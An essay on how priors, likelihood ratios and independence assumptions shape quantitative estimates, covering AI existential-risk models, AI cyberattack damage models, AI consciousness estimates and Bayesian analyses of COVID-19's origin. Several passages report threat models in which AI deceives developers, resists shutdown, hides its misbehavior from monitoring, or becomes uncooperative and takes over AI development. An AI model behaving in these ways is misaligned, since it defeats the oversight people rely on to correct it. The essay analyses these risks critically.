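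| Some of these systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. A critic can dispute one number and recalculate the total, as several reviewers did. But each probability is a posterior that combines prior and evidence without showing them separately, so someone who thinks a new finding makes the third step more likely has to decide for themselves how much to raise the 40%.

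Someone may also be unsure about every link in a long chain. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, each with a probability of 50%. The product is 1.6%. Now suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others.

| Steps at 80% | Share of cases | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 0.1% or less |
| 3 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 23% | 1.6% |
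| 5 | 9% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 2% | 26% |

The mean is still 1.6%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means:

$$E[p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2] \cdots E[p_6] = 0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

But the median has fallen to 0.4%. Lowering a step from 50% to 20% divides the product by 2.5, while raising one to 80% multiplies it by only 1.6, so a low step and a high step don't cancel out. The typical case has three of each:

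$$0.2^3 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.4\%$$

The cases with five or six high steps offset this in the mean. They are about a tenth of all cases but contribute two-thirds of the total.

### Which summary to report

In 2022 a health economist applied this idea to AI. The economist asked 42 people, recruited from online forums that discuss AI risk, for their probabilities for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. This version assumed that someone builds AGI and covered only catastrophes from AI that people can't control. A simulation then ran 5,000 times. In each run it picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers.

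Ignoring the disagreement between respondents gave a risk of 18.7%. The simulated risks had a mean of about 9.6%, but roughly half were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or more. The economist's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across all the runs. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

Critics objected to the headline figure. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. If a win pays \$80 and a loss costs \$20, the bet is worth \$5 on average, so you should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would lead you to wrongly refuse.

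The economist replied that the debate should be about the shape of the distribution rather than its average. If research can reveal whether the risk is 1% or 50%, funders should pay for it and prepare a separate plan for each case. The economist is right about the value of such research, and the mean alone wouldn't show how much it could reveal. But someone who has to act before finding out, like the government in Jones's spending model, should use the mean, even though more than half of the simulated worlds are low-risk.

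The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the steps being independent. In the example with six steps, suppose one hidden fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, makes every step 20% or every step 80%. The mean then rises from 1.6% to 13%. Similarly, in the survey, the mean was 17.3% when the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the results, but 9.6% when the simulation mixed answers from different people. Pessimists tend to be pessimistic about several steps at once, so mixing their answers with optimists' breaks up the combinations that give the highest risk.

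Whether to mix answers from different respondents depends on why each person's answers tend to go together. Mixing may remove a bias if pessimists are gloomy by temperament, but it removes a real possibility if they share a view of how AI works that might be correct. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Both calculations also give every respondent equal weight, so they average over a set of priors instead of reporting the set.

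In 2023 another group built an interactive model for people with differing views of AI risk. Users had to accept the model's structure, but they could enter their own probabilities and see the result, so the group did not have to choose weights for everyone.

### SaferAI's cyberattack models

More recent models try to base their inputs on tests of AI systems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as setting out the paths from a hazard to harm and estimating how likely and severe each one is, and they say analysts should do both together. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which has also published a method for this kind of modeling and nine models of cyberattacks that use AI.

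Each model estimates the expected damage from one kind of attack in a year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

SaferAI breaks the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. It first estimates every input for attackers without AI. Experts then estimate how the inputs would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. For one attack, on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts did this over two rounds, with a discussion in between. That took eight weeks and cost \$10,000, so SaferAI used language models instead of experts for the other attacks. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws inputs from the estimated ranges.

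The main input that varies is AI capability. For the attack on small businesses, SaferAI compares attackers with no AI, with the best AI agents of late 2025, and with a hypothetical agent that solves every problem in two test sets, BountyBench (real software flaws that companies paid people to find) and Cybench (hacking puzzles). Both the estimated damage and its uncertainty rise with capability. The damage estimate depends much more on BountyBench results than on Cybench results. This is useful to people who design tests, though it partly reflects how relevant the experts thought each set was.

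For these models, experts directly estimate the probability that a step succeeds given a certain test score. The score is then used to look up one of those estimates, not to update a prior by Bayes' rule. A reader with a different prior can't recover a likelihood ratio from the table of estimates and use it to update that prior.

The models also assume that defenders don't change their behavior as AI improves. One critic pointed out that profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defense, and either effect could greatly change the total damage. The critic thought asking experts for that total directly might be better. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. They accepted that errors in combining the narrow answers might cancel out the gain, and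 they haven't yet compared the two approaches.

SaferAI's models also treat their inputs as independent. Touzet and colleagues had criticized published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook links between probabilities. SaferAI left these links out of its own models because experts would have to estimate them too and might do so badly.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But the number of possible links between inputs grows quickly. Five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45, so a model that includes every link can require more guesses about the links than about the inputs.

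### A simulation of losing control

A simulation published in June 2026 shows how assuming independence can narrow a range. Its estimate of the probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 is 12.8%, and 90% of its runs fall between 11.3% and 14.4%, a narrow range for a question on which experts differ so much.

The model has six threats, such as AI that deceives its developers or resists being shut down, and two or three barriers against each. Every input has a low, a most likely and a high value. For deception, the most likely values are 20% for the threat and 60%, 50% and 45% for the failure of its three barriers, which gives

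$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%$$

The model adds up the six results. It does this 1,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range.

| What varies | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| All inputs, drawn independently (90% of runs) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Success of alignment techniques, all low or all high | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| Probability of the six threats, all low or all high | 8.2% to 17.9% |
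| Every input at its most favorable or least favorable value | 4.3% to 30% |

The first three rows come from the study, and the last is calculated from the study's formula and ranges. Varying only the threats (third row) changes the answer more than varying every input (first row), because all six threats move together in the third row. In the first row the inputs vary separately, so a high value for one threat is usually offset by a low value for another.

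The truth probably lies between full independence and the last row. Alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six threats, and someone who overestimates how well they work against one will probably overestimate them against the other two. The study states that it assumes independence and that linked failures could raise the risk. It still presents the narrow range as a sign of robustness, although the range mostly measures how well independent errors cancel.

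The ranges are also guesses. For many inputs, the authors report in their table of sources that they found no direct figure and inferred one. They find that their result agrees with expert surveys, but they used some of the same surveys to choose the inputs, so treating the agreement as support counts that evidence twice.

A second result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, is misleading for a different reason. The study presents it as the severity if people lose control, and concludes that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. But the formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The figure is therefore low mainly because losing control is unlikely in the model, and it is a poor guide to how bad the result would be. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the scores for six consequences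 that can happen together.

### EleutherAI's model of oversight

In 2026, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published a model of whether people will keep control of AI systems that do most of the work of building later AI systems. The model combines ordinary sensitivity analysis with a Bayesian update.

The model divides this work into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee the next generation of AI, and uncooperative work makes that harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and developers find and fix part of the problem. Let $q$ be the uncooperative share of the work, $k$ the leakage rate, $r$ the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces compared with cooperative work, $f$ the share of the problem that developers fix, and $F$ total output. Once AI does nearly all the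 work, the share settles where

$$q = \frac{(1-f)\,[\,k(1-q) + rq\,]}{F}$$

EleutherAI's central estimates, 0.062 for $k$ and 1 for $r$, lead to an uncooperative share of about 25%. At that level, leakage produces about 5 units of uncooperative work for every 100 units of AI work, and reproduction produces 25. Developers fix about a fifth of these 30, leaving 24. Some fixes destroy work, so total output is 96, and 24 out of 96 is 25%.

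EleutherAI considers a share above 10% high-risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It then changes one input at a time to find what would bring the share below 10%.

| Input | Change needed to get below 10% |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work | At least 30% slower than cooperative work |
| Effort on monitoring | About 3 times as much |
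| Speed of fixing known problems | About 6 times as fast |
| Uncooperative share today, centrally 5% | No change is enough |

Today's share doesn't affect the results in this table because, with the leakage rate fixed at 0.062, the model reaches the same end state from any starting share. But EleutherAI calculated that rate from today's share. If today's share were 10% instead of 5%, the same calculation would roughly double the leakage rate, and the model would then end in a complete takeover by uncooperative AI. The table doesn't show this because it changes one input at a time.

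Another assumption, that all the misbehavior developers now observe could spread to later AI systems, changes the answer more than most of the inputs do. EleutherAI says the assumption isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehavior can spread, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also holds leakage, the reproduction rates and government policy constant throughout a run, although all three would probably change as AI improves.

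The update comes from a simulation with randomly drawn inputs, in which 35% of worlds end well. EleutherAI asks what people could learn once AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. The share of worlds that end well rises to 60% if the observed rate of misbehavior is then no higher than today's, and falls to 29% if it is higher.

These three numbers are enough to calculate the likelihood ratios. The reassuring result raises the odds of a good ending from 35:65 to 60:40, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The alarming result has a ratio of about 0.76. Readers who reject the 35% prior can apply these ratios to their own.

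| Prior for a good ending | Misbehavior no higher than today | Misbehavior higher than today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 8% |
| 35% (EleutherAI) | 60% | 29% |
| 70% | 87% | 64% |

The alarming result changes no one's probability much, because about four-fifths of the simulated worlds produce it, including most of those that end well. Waiting until AI does five times as much of the work as people makes the test stronger. EleutherAI's prior would then become 79% or 22%, depending on the result, but there would be less time to act.

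The ratios also depend on which good and bad worlds the simulation contains. Some bad worlds look harmless because the AI systems hide their misbehavior well. A low rate of misbehavior is weaker evidence of a good world for a reader who thinks such worlds are more common than EleutherAI does. For every good path in the simulation, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehavior rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely, so no amount of this kind of evidence would distinguish the two.

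### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose figures for 2100 came up earlier, varied the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

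| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The pace of progress matters most in the short run. The risk under rapid progress is more than 12 times the risk under slower progress for 2030, and 5 times for the later dates. Averaging the two scenarios as before, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance would put the risk by 2050 at 2.2%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance would put the risk at 4.2%.

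That difference is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters, which a table of medians leaves out. A skeptic and a pessimist could both accept that rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely and still differ by a factor of a hundred in each column. The scenarios also don't hold everything else fixed. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill so many people, so their answers depend partly on how they think governments would respond.

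Those smaller disasters could eventually provide evidence. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2050. To update on such an event, readers would need to know how much more likely it is in worlds heading for catastrophe than in other worlds, and the published medians don't include that.

### Agreement on rankings

Jackson and colleagues warn that the conclusions of AI risk models can change significantly as their inputs vary within plausible ranges. Nobody can check the models against past catastrophes, so the workshop's participants suggested checking parts of them. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and analysts can compare the result with the experts' estimate. An error in an input matters less if the model's answer hardly changes when that input varies widely.

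Participants also favored using several models with different assumptions. Climate scientists and epidemiologists sometimes average their models, giving more weight to those with a better record of prediction. AI risk models have no such record, so the weights would be another judgment people disagree on. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on levels. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safety measure above another.

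Carlsmith's chain shows why this can happen. Suppose one measure lowers the probability of the third step from 40% to 30%, and another lowers that of the fifth from 40% to 35%. The first removes a quarter of the total risk and the second an eighth, whatever the probabilities of the other four steps. A skeptic who gives one of those four steps a tenth of Carlsmith's probability will still prefer the first measure.

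If the two measures cost the same, a funder with a fixed budget may need only that ranking. A government deciding whether to act also needs to know how much risk each measure removes. With Carlsmith's total of 5%, the two measures remove about 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points of risk. With the skeptic's total of 0.5%, they remove 0.13 and 0.06. If a measure has to remove at least half a percentage point to justify its cost, both are justified under Carlsmith's total, but neither is under the skeptic's.

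Agreement on rankings is also weaker evidence when the models have the same structure. Any two chains that share the third and fifth steps will rank these measures the same way, because they multiply their steps. In EleutherAI's model, by contrast, developers can fix only the problems they have found, so the value of faster fixing depends on monitoring. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8% unless monitoring improves too. A ranking that held in both kinds of model would be more convincing than one that held in ten versions of the same chain.

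## AI consciousness estimates under five different priors

Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization, built the Digital Consciousness Model to estimate the probability that AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. The model produces an estimate for each of several priors. People may be harming AI systems by treating them as tools if the systems are conscious, but if people wrongly believe they are, machines may get consideration at the expense of humans and animals.

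On January 23, 2026, arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues announced the model in *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues give the technical details in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026).

### Stances, features and indicators

Experts disagree about what consciousness depends on, so the model includes 13 "stances" on the question. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialized processes. Others are closer to rules of thumb, such as judging a system by whether talking to it feels like talking to a person.

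Under each stance, some of 20 general features, such as attention or intelligence, count as evidence for consciousness. Most features are hard to observe directly, so the model infers them from 206 indicators, such as whether a system consists mainly of carbon compounds and whether it can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. A layer of 70 subfeatures between the features and the indicators stops large groups of similar tests from dominating. For example, twenty tests of grammar shouldn't outweigh two tests of meaning just because there are more of them.

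In this hierarchical Bayesian model, evidence about the indicators changes the probabilities of the features, which in turn change the probability of consciousness. For every link, the team chose how much more common a feature is in conscious systems ("support") and how rare it is in other systems ("demandingness"). A feature with the highest setting for both has a likelihood ratio of about 45 if present and 0.1 if absent. A feature with strong support that most unconscious systems also have has a ratio of only 1.1 if present, but 0.14 if absent.

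Experts estimated the probability that each system has each indicator. The software uses these probabilities to randomly mark each indicator as present or absent, repeats this hundreds of times, and calculates a posterior for every draw under each stance. The team then combines the stances, weighting them by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them.

### Results from a prior of one in six

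Shiller and colleagues gave every system the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six. They chose it partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim it is correct. The posterior applies to someone who encounters a new kind of being and learns only its indicators.

| System | Source of the indicator data | Median posterior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
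| Humans | The team | 85% | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 49% | 4.6 |
| Language models from 2024 | 16 experts, 10 of whom answered only some questions | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | The team | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The language models include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus but no recent reasoning models, so the 8% estimate doesn't apply to the far more capable systems of late 2026. In August, *The Economist* published an article using the same model and indicators with newer data.

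The team worked backwards from the posteriors to get the likelihood ratios. For the language models, posterior odds of 8 to 92 divided by prior odds of 1 to 5 give 0.43. The same calculation for ELIZA gives 0.03. Rounding ELIZA's posterior from 0.6% up to 1% first would give 0.05.

The medians hide large differences between stances. Estimates for language models ranged from 2% to 57%, with the lowest under stances based on biological similarity and electromagnetic fields and the highest under one based on cognitive complexity. Estimates for chickens ranged from 20% to 82%, and were higher than those for language models under every stance except the ones based on cognitive complexity and resemblance to a person. ELIZA's estimate was no higher than 3% under any stance, so the stances that give language models high estimates don't do the same for everything that can hold a conversation.

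### The other four priors

Shiller and colleagues repeated the analysis with a "low" prior of 10%, a "high" prior of 90%, and two priors with a mean of 50%. The "uniform" prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while the "moderate" prior is more concentrated around 50%. Their charts show that the posteriors depend heavily on the prior. The probability that humans are conscious rises to 95% with a prior of 50%, and becomes almost certain with a prior of 90%.

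If the likelihood ratios were the same for every prior, the posteriors would be as follows (using 0.03 for ELIZA):

| Prior | ELIZA | Language models | Chickens | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10% | 0.3% | 5% | 34% | 76% |
| Baseline, one in six | 0.6% | 8% | 48% | 85% |
| Uniform or moderate, 50% | 3% | 30% | 82% | 97% |
| High, 90% | 21% | 79% | 98% | 99.6% |

With a 50% prior, the estimate for humans is 97% here and 95% in the paper. The likelihood ratio here is 28, while the paper's 95% corresponds to a ratio of 19. Averaging over stances could explain the difference. With the same prior, estimates for humans would range from about 88% under the least favorable stance to about 99% under the most favorable. No stance can exceed 100%, so the weaker ones lower an average more than they lower a median.

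The strength of the prior should make no difference. In the paper's formulas, the prior probability of consciousness is itself uncertain, but if the model assesses one system at a time, as it did here, only the mean of the prior affects the posterior. The uniform and moderate priors have the same mean, so they should give the same posterior. (The strength would matter if the model assessed many systems together, because each would then be evidence about how common consciousness is.)

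Under one stance, however, the evidence on language models raised the probability of consciousness from the uniform prior and lowered it from the moderate one. This stance is a version of recurrent processing theory, which associates consciousness with processing that loops back on itself. Shiller and colleagues suggest that uncertainty within the stance has more effect when the prior is weaker. Their formulas rule this out for a single system, so random variation between simulations is a likelier explanation. If the evidence is almost neutral under this stance, a little noise could push the two results to opposite sides of 50%.

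### Direction and order

Shiller and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends on a prior they don't defend. They publish the posteriors to be open about how the model works, and for readers who accept one of the priors. They tentatively endorse the direction and strength of each update and the order of the four systems. The direction and order generally stayed the same for all five priors.

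Checking for this consistency can reveal a fault in the software, but it can't show whether the likelihood ratios are right. Within a single stance, a likelihood ratio below 1 lowers every prior between 0 and 1, and if two systems start with the same prior, the one with the higher ratio always ends with the higher posterior. Apart from noise, changing the prior could not have changed either result.

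The order also depends on giving every system the same prior. The evidence favors chickens over language models by a factor of about 11, so someone whose prior odds favor language models by more than that will still rank them higher. For example, priors of 50% for language models and 5% for chickens give posteriors of 30% and 19%. Shiller and colleagues also show results for readers who start out favoring chickens and humans, with priors of 90% for both and 10% for the two AI systems. These readers need a reason for their priors that isn't already among the indicators. Someone who starts at 10% because computers aren't alive will count that fact twice, because the model already includes it as an indicator.

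### Averages and medians

Shiller and colleagues' overall estimate of 8% for language models is the median of all the simulation runs pooled together, although they describe it as a weighted average of the stances. The median for language models was above one in six under four stances, including 57% under one of them, and at least 2% under every stance. With the experts' weights, these medians must average at least 10%, so the 8% can't be their weighted average.

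For a median, a single likelihood ratio works with any prior, because multiplying the odds in every run by the same number doesn't change which run is in the middle. An average behaves differently. Take just the highest and lowest stances for language models, at 57% and 2%, and give them equal weight:

| Prior | Highest stance | Lowest stance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
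| 50% | 87% | 9% | 48% |
| 90% | 98% | 48% | 73% |

The same evidence raises the average across stances for someone who starts at 10% and lowers it for someone who starts at 50% or 90%. The unfavorable stance can't lower a low prior much, and the favorable stance can't raise a high prior much. The average can therefore rise or fall depending on the prior, even though each stance always moves the estimate in the same direction.

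This happens because the weights on the stances stay fixed. If the model updated them too, as in the earlier example of averaging four priors, the likelihood ratio would be the same for every prior. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining stances isn't Bayesian. They also say a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt the stance that produced it, but such scores don't affect the weights.

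### Objections to the priors

One critic thought that priors from 10% to 90% covered far too narrow a range, given that the team itself called them somewhat arbitrary, and suggested using priors from one in a million to 99.999%. With the published likelihood ratio, the probability that chickens are conscious would then range from about five in a million to almost 100%. The critic also worried more broadly that the choice of priors and evidence strengths determines nearly everything.

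A member of the team replied that people can check a prior by looking at its posteriors. The team would probably have reconsidered its prior of one in six if it had given very implausible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA. This is the reverse-Bayes method again. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that any being with all the indicators humans have is conscious. With a likelihood ratio of 28, that requires a prior of about 78%. The same prior gives the 2024 language models an awkwardly high 60% chance of being conscious.

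Most readers would probably reject that result and say the evidence for humans should be stronger. Shiller and colleagues partly agree. They point out that the model leaves out people's direct awareness of their own consciousness and may lack other important indicators. But an implausible posterior doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood ratio is wrong.

Another critic doubted that any current theory of consciousness is good enough to justify moving far from the prior, and so expected people with different priors to make little progress together. The team answered that the model could include this view as a fourteenth stance, on which every feature is very weak evidence. The critic found the results interesting but still saw little reason to update on them.

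### Assumptions shared by all five priors

The team set the strength of the evidence after reading the literature and consulting experts, and used the same settings for all five priors. In a separate test on 11 stances, it merged the nine levels of support and demandingness into five. The updates kept the same direction, but many became much smaller. On global workspace theory, the posterior for humans fell from about 80% to about 40%, so the likelihood ratio fell from 20 to about 3.3. That sixfold change is larger than the fivefold change in the odds from moving the prior from 50% to one in six.

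The model also assumes that indicators are independent given the presence or absence of the subfeature or feature above them. Shiller and colleagues call this unrealistic because many abilities have a common cause, so the model may count them more than once. They expect the subfeatures to reduce this double counting. The model makes the same assumption about features, so it can't properly represent a theory in which two features matter only in combination.

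The stance weights are the third thing that stays fixed. They are based on the average plausibility ratings of 13 experts, who disagreed sharply. Three rated the biological stance 9 out of 10, and two rated it 0. A critic wanted the team to draw the weights at random from a wide distribution instead. The team expected this to make very little difference, since giving every stance equal weight had produced almost the same results. The critic replied that the average result might not change much but the spread of results would grow.

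The ratings support the critic on this. The four stances that favored language models get 31% of the total weight when all stances count equally and 30% under the experts' average ratings, so the two methods' agreement is unsurprising. For individual experts, the share ranges from 15% to 41%. The critic also suspected that a 0 to 10 scale was too coarse for experts who consider a stance extremely unlikely. About one in eight ratings were zero, and seven of the 13 experts gave at least one zero, although a team member said that few ratings were zero.

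*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model that varies some of these assumptions. It groups theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether they depend on a system's behavior, computations, physical causal structure, bodily self-maintenance or interaction with an environment. Users decide how much weight to give each level and judge which indicators a system has. For current language models, the resulting probabilities of consciousness range from below 1% to about 80%, and the weights matter as much as the reading of the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this spread shows how sensitive the model is and is not an established range for the probability of consciousness. The two models' estimates are not independent, because Muñoz Morán worked on both models and the later one reuses the earlier one's labels for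 the strength of evidence.

They also explain why a likelihood ratio that works for humans may be wrong for a language model. A person's description of a feeling is good evidence of experience. A language model has learned from human writing and might produce the same description whether or not it feels anything, so the ratio should be closer to 1. If a test can't be applied to a system at all, the ratio should be exactly 1, because a missing result is different from a negative one. Their interactive tool lets users adjust which indicators count, but it uses the same human-based ratios for every system.

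## Re-analyses: assumptions that stay fixed while the prior varies

Comparing separate analyses of the same question is the easiest way to see what structural assumptions do. Several people have applied Bayes' rule to the origin of COVID-19, and they disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal (a natural origin) or leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred.

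### Five answers to one question

Rootclaim, a group that uses Bayes' rule on public controversies, held a debate on the subject for a stake of $100,000. Its founder, Saar Wilf, argued for a leak and Peter Miller argued for a natural origin. Both judges sided with Miller. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, tabulated the numbers that the debaters, the judges, Alexander himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan, gave for each piece of evidence. Multiplying them out separately for the prior and for everything else gives these results:

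| Analyst | Prior odds of a leak | Likelihood ratio of the other evidence | Final odds of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 to 1 | 6.7 | 530 to 1 |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 | 1/270 | 1 to 17 |
| Filan | 5 to 1 | 1/130 | 1 to 25 |
| Judge Will | 165 to 1 | 1/47,000 | 1 to 285 |
| Judge Eric | 128 to 1 | 1/170,000 | 1 to 1,300 |

Miller's figures are missing because his odds of a leak were below 1 in $10^{20}$. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander explains that Miller was trolling Wilf, who had mentioned very high odds for a leak during the debate.

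The priors in the table already reflect the outbreak's start in Wuhan, and all five favor a leak. They differ by a factor of 33, while the likelihood ratios differ by a factor of more than a million. Both judges' priors favored a leak more than Wilf's did. If everyone had used the same prior, the gap between Wilf's and Judge Eric's posterior odds would have grown from a factor of about 700,000 to 1.1 million.

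The line between prior and evidence is partly a choice. Alexander's table counts doubts about whether the Wuhan laboratory was doing the necessary research as evidence, but they could equally be part of the prior. If they are, the priors differ by a factor of about 190 and the likelihood ratios by a factor of about 17,000, so the likelihood ratios still account for most of the disagreement.

The judges' numbers may partly reflect verdicts they had already reached in other ways. Judge Eric wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before attempting the calculation, and doubted that it was an appropriate method. Judge Will was relieved when the result matched intuition.

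The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly wrote, in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), that the priors were less of a problem than the likelihoods, because it is unclear which facts count as data and because "lab leak" and "natural origin" each cover many stories. Fairfield and Charman, in *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, also propose separating the prior odds from the weight of the evidence, partly to find out where experts disagree.

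A likelihood ratio depends on how the analyst defines the outcome, which rival hypotheses they compare, how they estimate each likelihood, whether they treat pieces of evidence as independent, and which evidence they include. The analyst also chooses the range of priors. A table that varies only the prior within that range keeps all of these choices fixed, even if it has a hundred rows.

### The outcome and its rivals

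In *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, Weissman (2026) asks about any new human disease from the SARS family of viruses that spreads enough to attract attention. The 2003 SARS epidemic meets that definition, so Weissman expects one natural outbreak every 20 years. The judges asked about a serious coronavirus pandemic, which SARS was not, and Judge Eric expected one every 160 years. The difference between these rates changes the prior odds by a factor of eight.

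The definition also changes the likelihoods. The COVID-19 virus has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it spread between people. One of Alexander's commenters counts about 850 known SARS-like coronaviruses, and only this one has such a site. If the outcome is any natural infection of a person, a likelihood of 1 in 850 may seem reasonable. If the outcome is a pandemic, the site is much less surprising, because a virus without it might never have spread. Weissman therefore estimates a likelihood of 1 in 6 for a natural origin and 1 in 2 for a leak, a ratio of 3. With 1 in 850 for a natural origin, the ratio would be 425.

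Combining a prior from one definition with a likelihood from the other gives a meaningless posterior. Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt argued more generally in 2017 that a prior often makes sense only alongside a likelihood. For example, suppose a model predicts the probability of an accident from yes-or-no factors, and each factor's effect on the log odds has a standard normal prior. With one factor, the model almost never predicts a probability below 1% or above 99%. With 100 factors, it does so about 65% of the time, although the prior for each factor is the same. Gelman and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior and likelihood together to see whether the predictions are believable.

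The choice of hypotheses to compare can matter just as much. Weissman compares all natural origins with a leak from research like that proposed in DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal by the Wuhan Institute of Virology and its American partners. Other analysts concentrate on a natural origin at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market, which sold wild animals and had links to many early cases. Weissman thinks a natural outbreak of any kind had a 1 in 100 chance of starting in Wuhan, but puts the chance below 1 in 1,000 for an outbreak that came through the market wildlife trade, because Wuhan has a tiny share of that trade. Narrowing the natural hypothesis to that route would raise the likelihood ratio favoring a leak, based on the city alone, from 80 to more than 800.

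Varying the prior can't correct for hypotheses left out of the comparison. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025) multiplies four likelihood ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get 14,900 to 1 in favor of a lab leak. In 2021 a World Health Organization (WHO) panel called a leak "extremely unlikely", which Levin translates as prior odds of about 100 to 1 against. Even that prior gives posterior odds of 149 to 1 for a leak, so the conclusion looks robust. But Weissman, who also favors a leak, commented on Gelman's post that Levin's analysis considers only the market version of a natural origin, not the less specific ones.

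Levin calls the result robust to alternative specifications of the statistics. However, according to the blog post *Three Bayesian estimates*, the odds were 100 million to 1 when Levin presented preliminary results at a Hoover Institution workshop in July 2024. The published odds are lower by a factor of about 6,700, a much larger change than the hundredfold difference between even prior odds and the WHO panel's prior odds.

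### One disputed likelihood

Much of the disagreement in Alexander's table comes from a single row, for the fact that the first confirmed cases were at the Huanan market. Wilf gave this a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which is slight evidence against a leak. The other four people in the table above gave it between 1/330 and 1/2,000. Here is what happens if they keep all their other numbers but use Wilf's for the market:

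| Analyst | Probability of a leak | With Wilf's ratio for the market |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 5.6% | 94% |
| Filan | 3.8% | 87% |
| Judge Will | 0.3% | 64% |
| Judge Eric | 0.1% | 43% |

Miller argued that a leaked virus could surface anywhere, and only one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market. Wilf replied that this figure is only a likelihood. To get a likelihood ratio, it has to be divided by the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at that market, which Wilf put below 3%. Dividing 1/10,000 by 3% gives about 1/300. Wilf also thought markets were unusually good places for the virus to spread, because later outbreaks in several countries had started at seafood markets after periods without COVID. Alexander answered that most of those outbreaks began with imported frozen food or migrant workers, and nobody has found an earlier outbreak from which either could have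 brought the virus to Wuhan.

Wilf had a more general objection too. An analyst should rarely use odds as extreme as 1 in 10,000, because the argument behind them might be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had worked out the arithmetic in a 2010 paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. If $A$ means that an argument is sound, the probability of an event $X$ is

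$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose you are 99% sure of Miller's argument, but think that if it is wrong, a leak would have had a 10% chance of first appearing at the market. Then

$$0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900. More than 90% of this comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong, so making the argument itself more precise would hardly help.

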